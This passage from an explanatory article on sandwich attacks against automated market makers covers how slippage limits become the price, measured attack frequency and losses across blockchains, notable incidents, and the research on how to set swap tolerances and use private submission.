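The middle column gives Park's figures. In the last case, the victim pays about $571,000 for the same 100 ether, provided their balance and allowance cover it. The attacker's profit keeps growing because the cost of a fixed output rises without limit as the pool runs out of ether, whereas someone who swaps a fixed input can lose only that input.

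The right-hand column adds Uniswap's fee to the same trades, which makes the two smaller attacks lose money. The victim's purchase is only about 0.26% of the pool, too little to cover two fees of 0.3%. The largest attack still profits because it first removes over a quarter of the ether, which makes the victim's purchase much larger relative to what is left. A signed maximum 1% above the normal cost would have prevented that attack. The attacker could have bought only about 190 ether without making the victim's swap revert, and would have lost money on the trade.

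Park also proves that, ignoring fees, the attack works on any pool whose price follows a smooth convex curve, where each further unit costs more than the last. The x * y = k rule is one example.

### When a visible limit becomes the price

A trader signs a minimum as a fallback, hoping to get more. An attacker who can read the minimum and move the price pushes the price until the trader gets exactly that minimum, because each step towards it adds to the attacker's profit, while a step past it cancels the swap and the profit with it. In general, a limit tends to become the price when it is visible to somebody who controls the price. *Towards a Theory of Maximal Extractable Value I* (Kulkarni, Diamandis and Chitra, 2023) applies the same reasoning to a broad class of automated market makers. It calls a trader's limit loose if another trade could go first without making the trader's swap fail.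 In its model, the attacker increases that first trade until any further increase would make the swap fail.

An attacker can also profit when the pool would pay less than the user's minimum. In another of Bartoletti and colleagues' examples, a user offers 40 units of one token for at least 35 of the other, when the pool would pay only 28.6. The swap would fail on its own. But the tokens are worth the same elsewhere, so buying 40 units for 35 is a bargain. The attacker first trades in the opposite direction, which improves the pool's price until the user's swap returns exactly 35, and then restores the pool and keeps the difference. The user gets more than the pool was offering, but only the stated minimum.

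To push the victim's price to the limit, an attacker must know enough about the swap. Lin, Li and Lai (2026), in *How Much Must a Private Mempool Hide?*, work out what an attacker must know to guarantee a profit in a pool without fees. An attacker who knows the direction and the tolerance needs only a size that the swap is sure to exceed, not its exact size. A given front-run takes a larger share from a small swap than from a large one, so if the smallest possible swap would still go through, any larger one would too. That smallest size must be at least roughly the cost of the attack divided by the tolerance. With a reserve of 1,000,000 tokens, a tolerance of 2% and a cost of 100 tokens, the attacker has to know that the swap is larger than 4,976 tokens. An attacker willing to risk a loss could act on less information. If the attacker doesn't know which token the victim is buying, no single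 first trade can worsen the price in both directions.

*Quantifying Sub-Optimality in Routing for Automated Market Makers* (2026) compares real swaps made through services that choose pools for traders. It finds more exposure to sandwich attacks when swaps go through the public mempool, where anyone can see them before they execute. Exposure was negligible at CoW Swap, which handles orders privately and in batches. The services also differ in other ways, so visibility may not explain the whole difference.

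The attacker must also control the order of the trades. When Zhou and colleagues' sale slipped into a later block, they had to hold the token in the meantime, and anyone else could have moved its price. Bundles, which fix the order of trades, have since removed most of this risk. Without a guaranteed order, the attack is much less attractive. *Equal Opportunity* (2025) proposes an ordering system that removes this guarantee. In its worked example, the attacker's expected reward falls sharply and the attacker may lose $400.

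Finally, moving the price has to cost the attacker less than the gap is worth. The pool fee protects small swaps, and for swaps near the threshold size it can also make the attacker stop before the victim's output falls to the minimum. If somebody swaps 0.35 X in the example pool with a tolerance of 50%, the attacker's best first purchase is about 16 X, which costs the victim about a quarter of the quoted output instead of half. Park adds that a trader can make the attack unprofitable by setting a tight enough limit, or by offering a high enough network fee, if the attacker has to pay such a fee twice. This defence fails when the attacker is a validator, since validators do not have to pay themselves. A very tight limit also cancels the swap when the price moves for ordinary reasons.

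Competition between attackers does not help the victim. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, having ten attackers instead of one cut each attacker's expected profit by 91.5%, because they outbid one another on network fees. Lin and colleagues find something similar when equally capable attackers bid in an auction for the right to surround a swap. The winner pays its entire expected profit to whoever sells that right, and the victim still loses just as much.

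A shopper who announces a budget of $110 for a $100 item may still pay less than $110, because rival shops can compete with lower offers. A person who signs a swap through a particular pool has already chosen where to trade, so attackers compete only to capture the difference between the going price and the signed minimum.

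## How common are sandwich attacks, and what do they cost?

Ethereum's public record shows every swap and its position in the block, but not why anyone traded, so researchers infer sandwich attacks from the pattern of trades. Someone may buy a token just before another trader buys it and sell just after by chance. Every count therefore depends on the rule researchers use to separate attacks from coincidences.

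### Counting attacks on Ethereum

The longest recent series is in *No Place to Hide*, by Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026), who studied six blockchains from July 2023 to June 2026. They looked for cases where an account traded in a pool and then reversed the trade within five blocks, selling an amount within 1% of what it had bought. At least one other person's swap, in the same direction as the first trade, had to fall between those two trades.

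They then kept only bots that had at least 100 such patterns, profited from at least 60% of them, and made at least a quarter of all their swaps as part of them. This filter removes high-frequency traders who surround other people's swaps by accident, but it also removes anyone who attacks only occasionally.

| Swaps attacked | Attacks | Bots | Typical profit before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum, public mempool | 1,786,785 | 195 | about $10 |
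| Ethereum, sent privately | 30,607 | 7 | about $10 |
| Solana | 28,042,725 | 8,631 | $3.22 |
| Base | 1,889 | 4 | $0.16 |
| Arbitrum | 0 | 0 | none |

The public Ethereum count is sensitive to the one-quarter rule, but the private count hardly changes with it. Lowering the threshold to 10% of a bot's swaps raises the public count to 2.74 million, and raising it to 33% reduces the count to 0.76 million. Most of that drop comes from a single bot that made 985,291 of the attacks, which the 33% threshold excludes because sandwich trades were 29.3% of the bot's swaps.

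Mancino and Rezzoli (2025), in *Sandwiched and Silent*, counted 117,581 attacks on public swaps and 2,932 on private ones in November and December 2024. They started with labels from ZeroMEV, a service that classifies transactions, and required the same account to trade before and after the victim in one block. This check mattered most for private swaps, where only 3,126 of the 19,813 that ZeroMEV had labelled as victims passed.

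Even that figure is probably too high. Mancino and Rezzoli treated a swap as private if it was missing from an archive of the public mempool, so a gap in the archive could make a public swap look private. Heimbach and colleagues excluded hours with poor records, checked the rest against a second set of records, and found substantially fewer private attacks.

The same-block rule, by contrast, misses some attacks, because over 40% of the private attacks that Heimbach and colleagues found were spread across different blocks. An attacker who knows about a private swap often doesn't know exactly where it will land. In the median private attack, 58 transactions separated the attacker's first trade from the victim's swap, while attackers of public swaps usually traded immediately before and after. More than 60% of the victims of private attacks had used auctions that reveal pending swaps to outside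 traders, although this doesn't prove the auctions were the source of the leak.

### Solana and the layer-2 networks

Solana, a separate blockchain without a public mempool, has by far the most attacks. Heimbach and colleagues estimate that bots there made $383 million before fees and $345 million after. The number of attacks is again uncertain, with the estimate rising from 18.0 million to 34.9 million as the required share of a bot's swaps falls from 50% to 10%.

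Sandwich attacks on Solana peaked at 125,169 a day in early 2024, shortly before the software company Jito closed a service that had let bots watch pending transactions. Organisations that allocate deposits to validators then withdrew them from those they suspected of helping attackers. By late 2025 the rate had settled at about 20,000 attacks a day.

Attackers on Solana also changed their methods. Between June 2024 and February 2025, 84% of attacks consisted of three adjacent transactions. After October 2025 only 1% did, and nearly all the rest spanned more than one block. A detector that looked only for adjacent transactions would have missed almost all of these later attacks.

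Layer-2 networks process transactions separately and record the results on Ethereum. On most of the large ones, a single operator orders the transactions and keeps pending ones private. In *How to Serve Your Sandwich?*, Gogol, Schneider and colleagues (2026) searched five of these networks from January to September 2025 and found 54,527 patterns that looked like sandwiches, 50,952 of them on Base.

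About 95% of the patterns failed basic economic checks. A real attacker sells roughly what they bought and sizes the trade to suit the victim's swap, but the trades in these patterns were only weakly related in size. After fees, the median pattern lost money on every network, with losses ranging from $0.44 on ZKsync to $2.23 on Base. Gogol and colleagues concluded that most of the patterns were by-products of arbitrage.

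They searched only within single blocks, so they would have missed a bot that Heimbach and colleagues found on Base in early 2025. Three wallets there swapped similar amounts of WETH about every two minutes, more than 230 times. The bot bought in a block before each swap and sold in a block after it, apparently predicting the swaps without seeing them. It made only $206 before fees. Private submission could not have protected the wallets, because their past trades revealed their schedule.

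### What victims lose

Losses are harder to measure than attacks because they depend on how the victim's tokens are valued. The analytics company EigenPhi, which runs a widely used public dashboard, defines an attack in *Sandwich MEV* as a reordering that causes the user a loss and "possibly benefits the attacker", so its count can include attacks that made the attacker no money.

Flashbots' *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* examined 30 days of this dashboard's figures from around March 2026. Flashbots runs a service for private transactions. The dashboard listed $4.749 million in profit for sandwich bots, and three attacks accounted for about 99% of it. All three involved tokens that hardly anyone traded.

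In one of them, a user had swapped $1.44 of ether, and the dashboard reported a loss of $1.79 million. The token's contract took 90% of every transfer. The dashboard omitted this deduction, so it recorded the attacker as still holding tens of thousands of tokens, which it valued at a price inflated by the same mistake. The attacker had roughly broken even, and the user could have lost at most $1.44. In another case, the dashboard valued a token at $4.999 billion because the bot had sold a ten-billionth of one for 50 cents.

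Correcting these three errors reduces the average profit per attack from $76 to under $1, and the average loss per attacked trade from $98 to $22. The dashboard's averages imply about 62,000 attacks in the 30 days, so the corrected losses come to about $1.4 million, or $37 for every $1 million traded on Ethereum's decentralized exchanges (0.37 basis points). Other errors may remain, since Flashbots repriced only the three largest cases.

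The loss is spread unevenly. Flashbots says 95% of volume goes through private channels. If nearly all the losses fell on the other 5%, traders who used the public mempool lost about 7 basis points on average, or $740 per $1 million. That average is well below the 50 basis points that Uniswap's default tolerance allows, partly because many swaps are too small to be worth attacking.

For private swaps, Mancino and Rezzoli estimated losses of $409,237 in two months. The median loss was $26.85 and the mean was $137.47, so a few large losses account for much of the total. The dollar values may be unreliable, because the largest reported profit, $37,965, is far above the largest loss, $2,745. Either some of the profit did not come from the victims or the valuations are wrong.

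Bots that attack public swaps keep little of what they take. In the 30 days that Flashbots examined, the bots paid $1.404 million in network fees and payments for their place in the block. Excluding the three false profits, they kept about $49,000, roughly 3% of what they took.

Heimbach and colleagues studied private swaps that were exposed when Ethereum published blocks and then dropped them from the chain. Some of these swaps then appeared in the public mempool, where many bots could compete for them, and the median attack earned one cent after fees. Few bots noticed the swaps that were visible only in the dropped blocks, and the median attack on those earned $37.31. Average revenue before fees was similar, at $203 for the first group and $271 for the second.

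### Changes since 2021

In April 2021, attackers hit more than 84,000 swaps on Uniswap, or about 2,800 a day. From May 2020 to May 2021, they earned at least 64,217 ether, or roughly 5,000 a month. In the 30 days that Flashbots examined, the bots' corrected earnings were about 700 ether, even before subtracting the fees they paid.

The number of attacks may have fallen much less than attackers' takings. EigenPhi's figures for early 2026 work out to about 2,100 attacks a day, whereas Heimbach and colleagues' stricter count of public attacks dropped sharply from late 2024. The figures for 2021 and 2026 come from different methods, so it is uncertain how much the number changed. The fall in takings is probably too large to be explained by differences in method.

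The main reason is that most traders have left the public mempool. According to Heimbach and colleagues, the public share of Ethereum swaps fell from 60% in mid-2023 to below 20% by mid-2026. Mancino and Rezzoli followed 36,205 users and found that 37% sent their first private transaction within 60 days of their first public sandwich. Among people attacked seven times, the share was 54%. But private transactions rose from about 32% to 50% of all Ethereum transactions during the four-month study, so many of these users might have switched anyway. Those who switched had lost about as much as those who did not.

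Rosenmayr and Samadi (2026), in *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part I*, tracked priority fees, which traders pay to builders for a good place in a block. In early 2024, sandwich bots paid over 60% of the priority fees from automated trading strategies. Their share declined for two years, then recovered to between 35% and 51% in mid-2026.

This doesn't necessarily mean that more people were being attacked. A new bot had captured about a fifth of the sandwich market, and within four weeks the leading bot was paying three times as much per dollar traded. Rosenmayr and Samadi suggest that the two bots were bidding against each other. Their employer, the investment firm Greenfield, owns stakes in companies that build blocks and protect traders, but anyone can check the fees on the blockchain.

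### A swap with almost no minimum

On March 12, 2025, a trader tried to swap 220,800 USDC for USDT on Uniswap version 3. Both tokens are worth about a dollar, so the trader should have received nearly 220,800 USDT. Kaiko's *Charting the Q1 market chaos* (2025) reconstructs the trade from blockchain data.

1. An attacker sold nearly 20 million USDC to the pool, which pushed the price of USDC down from about one USDT to 0.024. Liquidity providers for such a pair place most of their deposits close to a price of one, so the price collapsed once the attacker had used up that liquidity.
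2. The trader's swap executed at the new price and returned 5,300 USDT.
3. The attacker bought the USDC back cheaply in the same block and paid the block builder about $200,000.

The trader lost about 215,500 USDT, and about 93% of that went to the builder. Michael Nadeau of the research site The DeFi Report put the attacker's profit at about $8,000, according to CriptoNoticias.

The swap did not revert, so its signed minimum was at most about 5,300 USDT, a slippage tolerance of at least 97.6%. A member of the Uniswap team said the trader had bypassed Uniswap's own interface, used the older version 3 router, and apparently set the slippage to 100%, which would make the minimum zero. Uniswap's default tolerance of 0.5% would have set the minimum at about 219,700 USDT and limited the loss to slippage to about 1,100 USDT.

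The same trader made six such swaps that day, exchanging a total of $732,583 for $18,636 (ForkLog, *Sandwich-attack victim swapped $732,583 for $18,636*, 2025). Nadeau wondered whether the trader was laundering money, but could not see why a launderer would give a builder $200,000.

Most attacks have much less room to move the price. According to EigenPhi's *The Flash-Loan-Enabled Sandwich Attack against Ethereum Foundation*, an attacker spent 1,632 WETH to raise the price of USDC in one pool by 0.46% just before the Ethereum Foundation sold 1,700 ether for USDC. That increase would fit within a tolerance of 0.5%. The Foundation received 2,738,345 USDC, so a 0.46% increase would have cost it at most about $13,000.

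### Jaredfromsubway.eth

One bot, Jaredfromsubway.eth, has dominated sandwich attacks on Ethereum since 2023. Its operator is unknown. EigenPhi's *Performance Appraisal of Jaredfromsubway.eth* found the bot's transactions in over 60% of Ethereum's blocks during one week in April 2023.

Cointelegraph Research used EigenPhi's data to produce the often repeated estimate that the bot carried out about 70% of Ethereum's sandwich attacks between November 2024 and October 2025. Using a separate classification of attacks, Rosenmayr and Samadi found that the bot usually paid between 70% and 85% of all priority fees from sandwich attacks. The two estimates support each other, but the second measures spending rather than the number of attacks. Rosenmayr and Samadi attribute the bot's long lead partly to its large stock of tokens, which gives it economies of scale.

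On June 20, 2026, somebody stole about $7.5 million of that stock. *Infamous Front-Running Crypto Bot 'Jaredfromsubway' Gets Tricked and Drained for $7.5M* (Torpey, 2026) describes the trap, based on an analysis by the security company Blockaid. Over several weeks, the thief deployed 66 counterfeit tokens, some imitating WETH, USDC and USDT, and set up sham pools that looked profitable. To trade through these pools, the bot's software granted allowances to helper contracts that the thief controlled.

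The first trades used up their allowances immediately, so the approvals looked harmless. Later trades left part of each allowance unused, and the helper contracts kept permission to spend the rest. Once enough unused allowance had built up, the thief used the contracts to withdraw real WETH, USDC and USDT.

Rosenmayr and Samadi put the jaredfromsubway bot's loss at over $15 million. According to The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot*, Blockaid and others valued the stolen tokens at $7.5 million, and a $15 million claim came from a social media account that was probably impersonating the bot's operator.

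The thief needed only the leftover allowances, not the bot's private key or a bad price on any trade. A strict minimum output on every trade would not have prevented the theft, because the final withdrawals were not swaps. The bot could have prevented it by cancelling the rest of each allowance right after the trade.

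## How wide should the tolerance be?

A tighter tolerance leaves less for an attacker to take, but makes the swap more likely to fail for ordinary reasons. In the example pool, cutting the tolerance from 1% to 0.1% means an earlier swap of about 0.05 X, instead of 0.53 X, is enough to cancel the trader's swap of 10 X. The trader then pays a network fee for nothing and has to try again.

Heimbach and Wattenhofer proposed an algorithm that weighs these costs for each swap. It calculates an attack threshold, below which no sandwich attack can make a profit, and a retry threshold, below which failures cost more than an attack would.

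### The attack threshold

An attacker pays a network fee on each of two trades and, valued at the pool's price, cannot earn more than the victim loses. The victim can lose at most the tolerance multiplied by the size of the swap. An attack therefore cannot pay if

tolerance × size < 2b

where b is the network fee for one swap and size is the value of the quoted output. The attack threshold is then

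attack threshold = 2b / size

Heimbach and Wattenhofer's text has the inequality the wrong way round, but their formula for the threshold is correct.

They assumed a fee of $4, which was typical when they wrote. The attack threshold is then 80% for a $10 swap, 0.8% for $1,000 and 0.08% for $10,000. Uniswap suggested 0.5% for every swap at the time, which matched the threshold only for swaps of $1,600. It was 160 times tighter than necessary for a $10 swap and about six times too loose for a $10,000 swap.

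Uniswap's warnings had the same fault. Its interface warned of front-running when someone entered a tolerance slightly under 8% for a $100 swap, even though nobody could have profited from attacking that swap. When someone entered the safe tolerance for a $10,000 swap, the interface warned that the swap might fail and suggested a higher tolerance.

### The retry threshold

For a large swap, a tolerance low enough to deter attackers may cause frequent failures. Heimbach and Wattenhofer estimate the expected cost of retrying, as a share of the swap, as

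retry cost = p / (1 − p) × (0.375b / size + move)

Here p is the probability that an attempt fails, so p / (1 − p) is the expected number of failures before a success. A failed swap uses about a quarter of the computation of a successful one, and the network fee can rise by up to an eighth from one block to the next. Adding these gives 0.375b. The last term, move, is how much the price has worsened, on average, when a swap fails.

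The trader's software can estimate p from the pool's recent history. If 5% of the price changes in the last 2,000 blocks (about seven hours) were worse than 0.10%, a swap with a 0.10% tolerance should fail about 5% of the time. For a $10,000 swap with a $4 fee and an assumed average move of 0.25%, the retry cost is 0.0526 × (0.015% + 0.25%), or 0.014%, which is $1.40. A sandwich attack at the same tolerance could cost the trader up to $10.

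As the tolerance tightens, the possible sandwich loss falls and the retry cost rises. The retry threshold is the tolerance at which they are equal. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. If the retry threshold is below the attack threshold, set the tolerance just under the attack threshold. This is the loosest setting that still makes an attack unprofitable, so it causes the fewest failures.
2. Otherwise, set the tolerance at the retry threshold. An attack may then be profitable, but at any tighter setting the trader would expect to lose more to failures than an attacker could take.

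The retry threshold is a compromise and not usually the cheapest setting, because the sum of the two costs need not be lowest where they are equal.

### The test on January 2021 data

Heimbach and Wattenhofer tested the algorithm on 120,000 blocks from January 2021, in eight Uniswap version 2 pools. They first measured how far prices moved from one block to the next, about 13 seconds later. Then they simulated swaps of five sizes in every block, from $10 to $100,000, using both the algorithm's tolerance and Uniswap's 0.5%. The table gives the average tolerance their method predicted for two failure rates.

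| Pool | Tolerance for 1% failures | Tolerance for 5% failures |
|---|---|---|
| USDC–WETH | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| DPI–WETH | 0.20% | 0.02% |
| WBTC–WETH | 0.12% | 0.01% |
| USDC–USDT | 0.09% | 0.01% |

USDC–WETH needed the widest tolerance because it was the busiest pool. DPI, a token that tracks an index of other tokens, needed a narrower one because in many blocks nobody traded it, so its price in the pool did not change. These rates apply to a swap that executes in the next block, and a swap that waits longer needs a wider tolerance.

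The next table shows the results for USDC–WETH, out of 120,000 simulated swaps of each size.

| Size | Failed, algorithm | Failed, 0.5% | Attacked, algorithm | Attacked, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0 | 253 | 0 | 0 |
| $1,000 | 36 | 253 | 0 | 0 |
| $10,000 | 6,814 | 253 | 0 | 119,747 |
| $100,000 | 14,697 | 253 | 101,371 | 119,747 |

The algorithm avoided every attack on the $10,000 swaps, but 5.7% of the swaps failed. Losses from attacks and retries averaged 0.014% of a swap's value, compared with 0.51% at Uniswap's setting. In the quieter LINK–WETH pool, the algorithm reduced the cost of a $10,000 swap by a factor of 312. It was less successful with $100,000 swaps in USDC–WETH, most of which remained open to attack. Heimbach and Wattenhofer suggest splitting swaps of that size into smaller ones.

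The attack counts are a worst case. Heimbach and Wattenhofer counted a swap as attacked whenever its size multiplied by its tolerance was at least two network fees, which leaves out the protection from the pool fee. In a pool with $50 million of each token and a 0.3% fee, even a $100,000 swap would be too small to attack. The estimated savings of a hundredfold or more are therefore probably too high for deep pools. The failure counts don't depend on this assumption, since they come from actual price changes.

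### Uniswap's calculated default

Uniswap's default has changed several times. Zhou and colleagues found that most traders in their sample of past swaps had allowed about 1%, the default at the time. Uniswap later lowered the default to 0.5%. Uniswap Labs then announced in *Auto Router V2* (2021) that its app would start to consider network costs and trade size, allowing more slippage on small swaps, where a retry is expensive compared with the amount traded.

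On March 16, 2023, Uniswap also began to tighten the tolerance for large swaps. Chemaya, Liu and colleagues, in *The Power of Default* (2024), give the new formula as

default tolerance = network fee / size

with a minimum of 0.1% and a maximum of 5%. Between those limits, this is half of Heimbach and Wattenhofer's attack threshold. The margin is useful because the network fee can fall after the trader signs, which makes an attack cheaper. With Uniswap's formula, the fee could fall by half before an attack became worthwhile.

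Chemaya and colleagues used the change as a natural experiment. Sushiswap, an exchange built from a copy of Uniswap's code, kept its default at 0.5%, so it served as the control group. The researchers collected every swap on both exchanges in March 2023 and recorded when each one reached the public mempool. They calculated the quote from the pool's state at that moment and compared it with the signed minimum, which gave them the tolerance for 1,187,141 swaps on Uniswap and 19,111 on Sushiswap.

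Many traders accepted the tolerance the interface suggested. The share of Uniswap swaps with a tolerance of 0.5% fell from 24% before the change to 4.7% afterwards, while the share at 0.1%, the new minimum, rose sixfold to 11%. On Sushiswap, 67% of swaps used the default. Some of the other Uniswap swaps probably came from bots, which Chemaya and colleagues did not try to separate from people.

Losses were measured across 824 pools that had well-known tokens and daily trading. They are the sum of the estimated loss from sandwich attacks and the network fees on swaps that failed because of the tolerance.

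| Traders | Loss per $100 before | Loss per $100 after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniswap, all | 3.7 cents | 1.7 cents | −54.7% |
| Uniswap, default setting | 13.7 cents | 1.4 cents | −90.0% |
| Sushiswap, all | 8.2 cents | 7.1 cents | −13.5% |
| Sushiswap, default setting | 13.7 cents | 13.0 cents | −4.9% |

Losses also fell somewhat on Sushiswap, so the new default may not explain the whole improvement. If Uniswap's losses would otherwise have fallen at Sushiswap's rate, the change reduced them by about 48% for all traders and 89% for those on the default. (The text of the study gives 4.9% as Sushiswap's overall decrease, but in its table that figure belongs to the default users.)

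The 90% result depends on a fairly small group, because Chemaya and colleagues could identify only 20,477 default swaps on Uniswap in these pools. They counted a swap as using the new default if its tolerance was within 20% of the formula's value, so someone who typed in 0.1% themselves could be counted as a default user. Even so, such a large difference between the two exchanges would be hard to explain without the change in the default.

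Failed swaps cost traders far less than sandwich attacks did. Over the month, 8,705 swaps failed because of their tolerance, which cost traders $79,457 in network fees, or about $9 each, while sandwich attacks cost them $16.6 million. Chemaya and colleagues also found that 81% of swaps had no slippage, and they suggest that the default could go below 0.1%. But the 81% figure covers only swaps that succeeded. Swaps that met the largest price movements were the most likely to fail, so the figure makes prices look steadier than they were.

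### What lower network fees change

Network fees have fallen by a factor of 20 or more since Heimbach and Wattenhofer's paper. The ethereum.org article *Building on Ethereum in 2026* (2026) puts the cost of a swap at about $0.21, based on average fees in April 2026. It attributes the fall to greater capacity and to layer-2 networks, which now carry about 95% of Ethereum's transactions. CoinLab's *Ethereum gas fees explained* (2026) sampled 40 blocks on November 26, 2026, and its figures imply a cost of about $0.02 for a typical Uniswap swap.

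The attack threshold has fallen in proportion:

| Size | Fee of $4 | Fee of $0.10 | Fee of $0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 80% | 2% | 0.4% |
| $100 | 8% | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| $1,000 | 0.8% | 0.02% | 0.004% |
| $10,000 | 0.08% | 0.002% | 0.0004% |

With a transaction fee of $4, a trader swapping $1,000 could set a tolerance of 0.5%, and the swap would rarely fail and still be too small to be worth attacking. With a fee of $0.10, the same trader would need a tolerance of 0.02% to avoid attack. In the USDC–WETH pool in January 2021, swaps with even a 0.03% tolerance would have failed about 10% of the time.

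Heimbach and Wattenhofer saw the start of this effect when they repeated their test with a $2 fee. The attack threshold for a $1,000 swap fell to 0.4%, just below Uniswap's 0.5% setting. The average simulated cost of such a swap at that setting rose from under two cents to about $5.50.

Their other results show roughly what the algorithm would do at today's fees, because the fee affects both of its thresholds mainly as a share of the swap. A $2,500 swap with a $0.10 fee and a $500 swap with a $0.02 fee both have the same ratio as a $100,000 swap with a $4 fee. If prices moved as they did in January 2021, the algorithm would treat these smaller swaps much as it treated the $100,000 ones. In USDC–WETH, 12% of those $100,000 swaps failed and 84% were open to attack.

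The algorithm would therefore usually fall back on the retry threshold. It could no longer rule out a profitable attack on most swaps, but it would still limit the damage. A failure rate of 12% implies a typical tolerance below 0.03%, so an attacker could take at most about $0.75 from a $2,500 swap. At a tolerance of 0.5%, the maximum would be $12.50. The pool fee still deters some attacks, but some pools charge as little as 0.01%. In a pool with $10 million of each token, a fee that low would protect only swaps below about $1,000.

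### What a failure really costs

Lower network fees also make failed swaps cheaper, which Heimbach and Wattenhofer's formula does not fully reflect. At a fee of $0.10, nearly all of their retry cost is the price movement that caused the failure. But a looser tolerance would not have spared the trader that movement. If the price worsens by 0.3%, a swap with a 0.5% tolerance goes through at the worse price, while a swap with a 0.1% tolerance fails and then faces roughly the same price on the next attempt. The failure itself adds only the fee, the delay, and the trouble of signing again.

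Shah, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *A Short Note on Setting Swap Parameters*, avoid this problem. They worked at the trading firm Jump Crypto and treated the choice as a single optimisation. They assume that nobody can predict the next price change, so waiting for another attempt costs nothing on average. The trader chooses the tolerance that maximises

w × E(fair price / price paid) − g / F

where w is the amount to swap, g is the network fee for each attempt, and F is the probability that an attempt succeeds. E is the average over successful attempts, and it includes whatever attackers take. A looser tolerance lowers this average because it gives attackers more room. It also raises F, which reduces the expected number of attempts, 1/F.

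Shah and colleagues did not test the model on data, but Heimbach and Wattenhofer's failure rates allow a rough estimate of the amounts involved. Tightening the tolerance from 0.27% to 0.03% in the USDC–WETH pool would have lowered the success rate from 99% to 90% and raised the expected number of attempts from 1.01 to 1.11. The extra tenth of an attempt costs $0.40 if the fee is $4 per attempt, and $0.01 if it is $0.10. On a $1,000 swap, the tighter setting reduces the trader's maximum loss to an attacker from $2.70 to $0.30.

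By this reasoning, traders should choose tighter tolerances when fees fall. A failed swap then mainly wastes the trader's time, which neither model includes. Someone who swaps $100 might reasonably risk losing 20 cents to avoid a one in ten chance of having to start again. For someone who swaps $100,000, the same extra tolerance puts $200 at risk.

### Splitting a large swap

Shah and colleagues also ask how large each swap should be. Because bigger swaps attract more extraction, they propose dividing a large order into equal parts and executing each in a separate block. The best size gives the most value per token after fees and attacks. It does not depend on the size of the whole order, so a trader with twice as much to sell should make twice as many swaps of the same size. This assumes the pool recovers after each swap, which is reasonable only if the pool is large and active compared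 with the order.

Splitting can also bring each part below Heimbach and Wattenhofer's attack threshold. For a tolerance s, no part can be larger than 2b/s, so the number of parts is the total multiplied by s/2b. Each part costs b, and the network fees therefore add up to

total × s / 2

A trader who wants to swap $100,000 at a tolerance of 0.1% would pay about $50 in fees to split the trade into enough parts to avoid a possible loss of $100. The total stays about the same whatever the network fee is, because a lower fee requires proportionally more parts. The trader would need 13 swaps at $4 each or 500 at $0.10 each.

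With one swap in each block, 500 swaps would take at least 100 minutes, and the price could move much more than 0.1% in that time. Putting several in the same block would be faster, but an attacker could surround them all with one pair of trades. Chemaya and colleagues found that about 6% of the successful attacks in their data had more than one victim. At today's fees, splitting a swap is therefore more useful for reducing price impact than for deterring attackers.

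### What interfaces choose now

Uniswap says its web app now sets the tolerance automatically between 0.5% and 5%, depending on network costs and the size of the swap. But in another article, Uniswap (2025) says the web app's tolerance usually starts at 0.1%. For its mobile wallet, Uniswap gives a range of 0.5% to 5.5% and lets users enter up to 20% themselves. Sushi, which runs Sushiswap, describes a fixed default of 0.5%.

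If the minimum is 0.5%, Uniswap's calculation now affects very few swaps. Assuming the app still divides the network fee by the swap's size, a fee of $0.10 gives a result above 0.5% only for swaps below $20. All other swaps get 0.5%, which Uniswap suggested before it introduced the calculation. At that setting, network fees alone would no longer deter attacks on swaps above $40.

The exchange PancakeSwap uses the same formula, also with limits of 0.5% and 5%, but not on layer-2 networks, where PancakeSwap says fees are too low to produce a useful tolerance. Traders on those networks get their previous setting or 0.5%. PancakeSwap still applies the formula on Ethereum, although a swap there now costs only a few cents.

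A trader can override these defaults. On a $10,000 swap, lowering the tolerance from 0.5% to 0.1% reduces the most an attacker can take from $50 to $10. In a pool as busy as USDC–WETH was in January 2021, about one such swap in 20 would fail and need another signature.

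## Can a trader keep a loose limit without losing the difference?

A trader can keep the limit loose and try to stop others from taking the difference. A sandwich attacker has to know about the swap before it executes and get a trade into the pool ahead of it. Private channels and encryption hide the swap. Auctions make several firms bid for the right to execute it, in the hope that competition returns the difference to the trader. Some exchanges change their pricing rules so that trading first earns nothing.

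### Private submission

Most Ethereum swaps already reach block builders through a private service such as Flashbots Protect. The signed terms stay the same, so the router would still let the example trader receive as little as 8.975 Y for 10 X. The service and the builders can read that minimum, and as EconoTimes' *Ethereum's Block Ordering Can Reward Searchers and Cut Swap Output* notes, the trader depends on the builders to keep the details private and not to trade ahead of the swap. Builders seem mostly to have done so, since researchers have detected far fewer attacks on private swaps than on public ones.

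A builder can include a private swap only in a block that it wins. If it wins a share q of blocks, the average wait is 12/q seconds. That is about 24 seconds with the largest builder, which wins half of all blocks, and two minutes with a builder that wins a tenth. Flashbots' *Gas Fee Refunds* describes a fast mode that shares the swap with every registered builder. The swap then executes sooner, but more firms can read it.

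According to Flashbots' *settings guide*, Protect tries to place a swap in one of the next 25 blocks, or within about five minutes. If only one builder received the swap, and that builder produced a tenth of the blocks, the swap would miss all 25 about 7% of the time. Because the 25-block limit is a setting of the service and not a term the trader signs, a builder that kept a copy could still execute the swap at any time before the signed deadline. The trader therefore still needs a short deadline.

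By default, Protect also keeps reverted transactions off the chain, which saves the trader the network fee. If a swap fails, the trader only has to wait and sign again. Someone who submits privately can therefore also set a tighter tolerance, which makes them less dependent on the builders' honesty.

### Rebates

Flashbots' MEV-Share gives searchers some information about a pending swap and lets them compete to trade immediately after it. Part of what they earn goes back to the trader. MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit available from choosing which transactions go into a block and in what order.

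The rebate mostly returns price impact rather than the gap. After the swap of 10 X, the example pool sells X for 0.827 Y. If other markets trade the tokens one for one, an arbitrageur can pay the pool 8.957 Y for 9.836 X, a gain of about 0.88 tokens after the pool fee. A 90% rebate would return 0.79 of that to the trader, while the whole gap at a 1% tolerance is 0.091 Y. In a pool with 10,000 of each token, the same swap would move the price by 0.2%, which is less than the 0.3% fee, so there would be no arbitrage profit to share.

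The 90% figure is doubtful. EconoTimes reported it in October 2026 as the trader's default share, but Flashbots' *MEV Refunds* promises only "a significant portion". The page said "up to 90%", a maximum rather than a default, until Flashbots deleted the number in an edit titled *Remove mentioning of 90% refund max for MEV-Share*. The signed swap also has no rebate condition, so a missing rebate cannot make it revert.

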